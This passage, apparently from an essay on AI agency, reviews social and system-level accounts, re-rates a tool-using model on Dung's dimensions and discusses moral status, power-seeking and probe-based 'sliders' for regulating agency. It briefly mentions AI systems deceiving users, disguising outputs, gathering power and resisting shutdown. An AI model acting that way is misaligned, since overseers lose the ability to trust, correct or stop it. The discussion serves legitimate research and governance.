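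The study measures how people perceive agency, so it can't establish how much agency Day had. The coding scheme also included a category for shared agency from the start, so it is less surprising that the study found some. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and most were young, with an average age of 24. The calendar determined Day's strategy, and 14 of the 18 people who met both strategies met the persistent one first. Differences between the strategies could therefore partly reflect how well people knew Day by then. The two coders settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed independently.

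The results are still good evidence that control of a conversation can pass back and forth and that both sides can contribute to it. But sharing control doesn't mean sharing the underlying capacities, just as two people rowing a boat share control of its course while each has only their own strength.

### Agency as something people grant

Some social scientists would say that the participants' perceptions are exactly what researchers should study. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the assumption, common in AI research, that agency is something an individual has. They argue that people attribute agency to one another in social life, so agency can vary with the observer and the setting. On this view, asking whether AI models have "increasing agency" makes no sense, and it is better to ask when people begin to treat the models as agents.

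They borrow two aspects of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* is about whether other people praise or blame the behaviour, recognise a right to act that way, and hold the agent to a duty. For example, if a trainee prints and sends a rude letter, the manager expects an explanation from the trainee, not from the printer.

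Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from the 1990s against this list. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They chose the definitions as typical examples, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is. They also criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting earlier definitions and their assumptions when building a broader framework.

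In practice, they worry about "agency washing", in which a company avoids blame by attributing harm to its AI agent. They would prefer *social licensing*, in which society decides which systems may act, in what domain, and who answers for them. California has done something like this with self-driving cars, granting permission and sometimes withdrawing it. For AI agents, they suggest asking whether users would blame the system, whether it could answer for its actions, and whether anyone would give it a gift and expect one back. They think these questions sound absurd for present systems, partly because people have little reason to blame a model that doesn't learn from blame. Memory weakens that reason, since a system that records a complaint may behave differently next time, but recording a complaint doesn't by itself make the system answerable to anyone.

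The criticism is strongest on accountability, because no measurement of a model could show who ought to compensate a customer whose account the model emptied. But the criticism leaves out too much as a general theory of agency, because a bacterium is accountable to nobody and still swims towards food. It also has trouble with the participant who believed that Day had learned. On this view, Day really was an agent to that participant at the time, yet the belief about learning was false, and the participant gave it up after seeing the evidence.

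### The case for an identifiable system

There is also a practical reply to the social view. Holding somebody responsible, testing for safety and licensing all require an identifiable system. A crash test needs a particular car, and a court investigating the emptied account has to know which model was running, what its harness allowed and who gave it the password.

The individual model is usually too small a unit for these purposes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose assessing a configured system,

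*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*),

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment, and *U* the person or institution that delegates the task and the authority to do it. People whom the system affects are not part of *U*, because they may suffer the consequences without having delegated anything. Zhu and Cai say that they need separate ways to complain and obtain a remedy.

This answers much of the social criticism. Investigators also examine how authority was delegated, and a company can't blame "the agent" without saying who configured it and for whom. Testers can measure how often the configured system acts without approval, while courts and legislators decide who answers for the result. It is consistent to treat some abilities as properties of a system and accountability as a relation between people.

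Zhu and Cai go further and describe agency itself as a property of the configured system, including its environment. Their evidence doesn't require this stronger claim. For example, they cite a coding agent whose designers argued that its interface with the computer strongly affects its behaviour. This supports the explanatory claim that a test report must state the whole configuration.

### One model rated twice

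Dung's examples show how quickly ratings of agency can become outdated. His verdicts that ChatGPT lacks autonomy and that language models lack efficacy are from about 2023, since he cites a talk he accessed in May of that year. He limited the efficacy verdict to unaugmented models, so today's tool-using systems don't refute it, but they make it a poor guide to how people now use language models.

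GPT-6 Astra is a suitable current model to rate again because its ARC-AGI-3 scores depended so much on its harness. The table rates two versions of it. The chat version only answers messages and keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. The other version runs commands, saves notes and a record of unfinished tasks, and chooses when to run next, while a person watches and can stop it. Both configurations are assumed and don't describe particular products. As before, 0 means absent, 1 minimal and 2 more than minimal, and the ratings are judgements, not measurements.

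| Dimension | Chat model | With tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 2 |
| Efficacy | 0 | 1 |
| Planning | 1 | 2 |
| Intentionality | unsettled | unsettled |

The rating for goal-directedness is based on Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which looks like goal-directed control. The evidence is less direct for the chat version because a harness supplied the observations in the games. In 2025, Miehling and colleagues credited language models only with correlations between prompts and responses, and ranked them below self-driving cars at representing the consequences of actions. If that assessment is still accepted, both ratings would fall to 1.

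Autonomy changes most, because only the second version starts running on its own, at times that depend on its earlier work. Both versions have learned most of what they can do. If the harness made the second version wait for an instruction each time, its autonomy rating would return to 0.

Efficacy gets a 1 because Dung gives a low rating to systems that act under human supervision. He reserves the high rating for systems that act on the physical world without assistance or monitoring. That condition suits software poorly, since a robot arm stacking blocks in a laboratory would meet it more easily than a program that moves money between real bank accounts. Zhu and Cai point out that a short call to another program can affect a bank or a hospital, while a large virtual world may run inside a simulator that anyone can reset. If the tool-using version had access to live services and nobody supervised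 it, a 2 would seem fairer.

Dung observes that a chatbot's ability to plan over long periods is severely limited if it can't carry knowledge from one conversation to another. Saved notes remove some of that limit, but "memory" covers several things. Zhu and Cai distinguish the text of the current conversation, records of past episodes, a task the system can resume, a skill it has learned, and lasting authority. For example, an assistant might remember that it was halfway through paying an invoice after its permission to pay had expired, so it could still plan the payment but couldn't make it.

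Intentionality is the hardest dimension to rate. Dung treats having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons as together sufficient for it, but leaves open whether a system could have it without them. A language model can write about its reasons, but Timaite and Castelle note that the relationship between these explanations and the model's earlier outputs is doubtful. Memory could make revised beliefs last longer, but that wouldn't settle whether the model reflects on them.

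Tools and memory seem unlikely to lower the system's rating for intentionality, whatever that rating should be. If they don't, the tool-using version rates at least as high as the chat version on all five dimensions and higher on three. It then has more agency on Dung's account for any positive weighting of the dimensions, even though both versions use the same model.

An AI system can gain agency without becoming more competent. Zhu and Cai found evidence that AI systems can now take more kinds of action, but weaker evidence that they complete tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authority. If a system succeeds in 80% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, it will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Connecting it to more services makes its failures more damaging without making them less frequent.

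### Moral status and power-seeking

Dung suggests two ethical uses for profiles and calls the main claims behind both controversial. One concerns *moral status*, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think that a form of agency could also be enough. Dung doesn't endorse their view, but his dimensions help state it precisely. A being with no goals has no interests grounded in agency. Minimal goal-directedness isn't sufficient, because a bacterium's preferences may not matter to the bacterium. Long-term plans give a being more interests but don't show that any of them count morally. The most promising candidate for a sufficient form of agency is the ability to endorse one's interests on reflection. This ability belongs to intentionality, the dimension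 hardest to rate in current AI.

Combined systems make this use of profiles harder. If an assistant's long-term plans exist mainly in its saved notes, deleting the notes would end those plans without changing the model. Someone who thinks that frustrating a being's long-term plans can wrong it would have to decide whether that being is the model, the notes or the two together.

The other use concerns *power-seeking*, in which an AI system gathers resources or influence to serve its goals and may end up taking power from people. Dung argues that a system that depends on prompts can't keep gathering resources by itself, and that people can stop helping one that needs them to act. Low ratings for autonomy and efficacy are therefore reassuring but not conclusive, because people could use such a system to harm others, and the system could deceive its users or find ways to become more independent.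 He leaves open whether intentionality raises or lowers the danger, since a system that reflects on its goals might become less predictable or might reject power-seeking.

In the table above, adding the harness removes both of the reassuring zeros. This is the strongest practical reason to rate deployed systems and not only models, because a safety assessment of the chat version would not cover the version with tools. But Dung himself describes the argument from profiles to danger as speculative, and he offers no test of whether systems with high ratings seek power more often.

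### Governing by profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their four dimensions partly for governance. With separate grades for autonomy and efficacy, a regulator could let a hospital's scheduling system work alone as long as it can only suggest appointments, and require a person's approval once it can also cancel operations. Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* and propose that policymakers set limits on agency for each industry. The experiments on causal responsibility that used these dimensions tested only how people assign responsibility. Rules based on the dimensions would need to be tested separately for whether they prevent harm.

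Boddy and Joseph also propose a way to measure and adjust their own three dimensions, preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, inside a model. They would train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a property from a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes internally. One probe would read the current level of, say, persistence. Another would supply a direction *v* in which to push the model's internal state *h*:

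*h* → *h* + α*v*,

where α is the strength of the push. An operator would set a target between −1 and 1. If the reading were 0.4 and the target −0.5, a controller would change α and read again until the two matched. The operator would see only a slider for each dimension.

They suggest low rigidity, low independence and high persistence for an AI agent that looks after critical infrastructure, and more independence for a research assistant. Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and set a maximum level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher measured agency. Setting a separate maximum for each dimension would avoid having to choose weights to combine them into a single "agency level".

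Boddy and Joseph present the sliders as a hypothesis that needs empirical validation. The sliders build on an earlier dashboard that lets users see and change a chat model's representation of their age, gender, education and social position. The dashboard's success is encouraging, but a model's representation of its user's age is a much simpler target than its tendency to persist with a goal over a long task.

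Boddy and Joseph prefer readings from inside the model because a deceptive system might disguise its outputs. However, these probes can miss what the harness contributes. If two companies run the same model with the same slider settings, but only one requires a person to approve each payment, the probes could give identical readings even though the other company's system can spend money unsupervised. A regulator or insurer would therefore have to inspect the harness as well.

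Goal persistence raises a further difficulty, because what counts as an obstacle depends on the situation. An agent that keeps a power station running should work around a broken sensor but give way when an engineer tries to shut it down. Turning persistence up might make it resist both more strongly, and turning it down might make it give up too easily on the sensor. A test of the sliders would have to include both kinds of obstacle.
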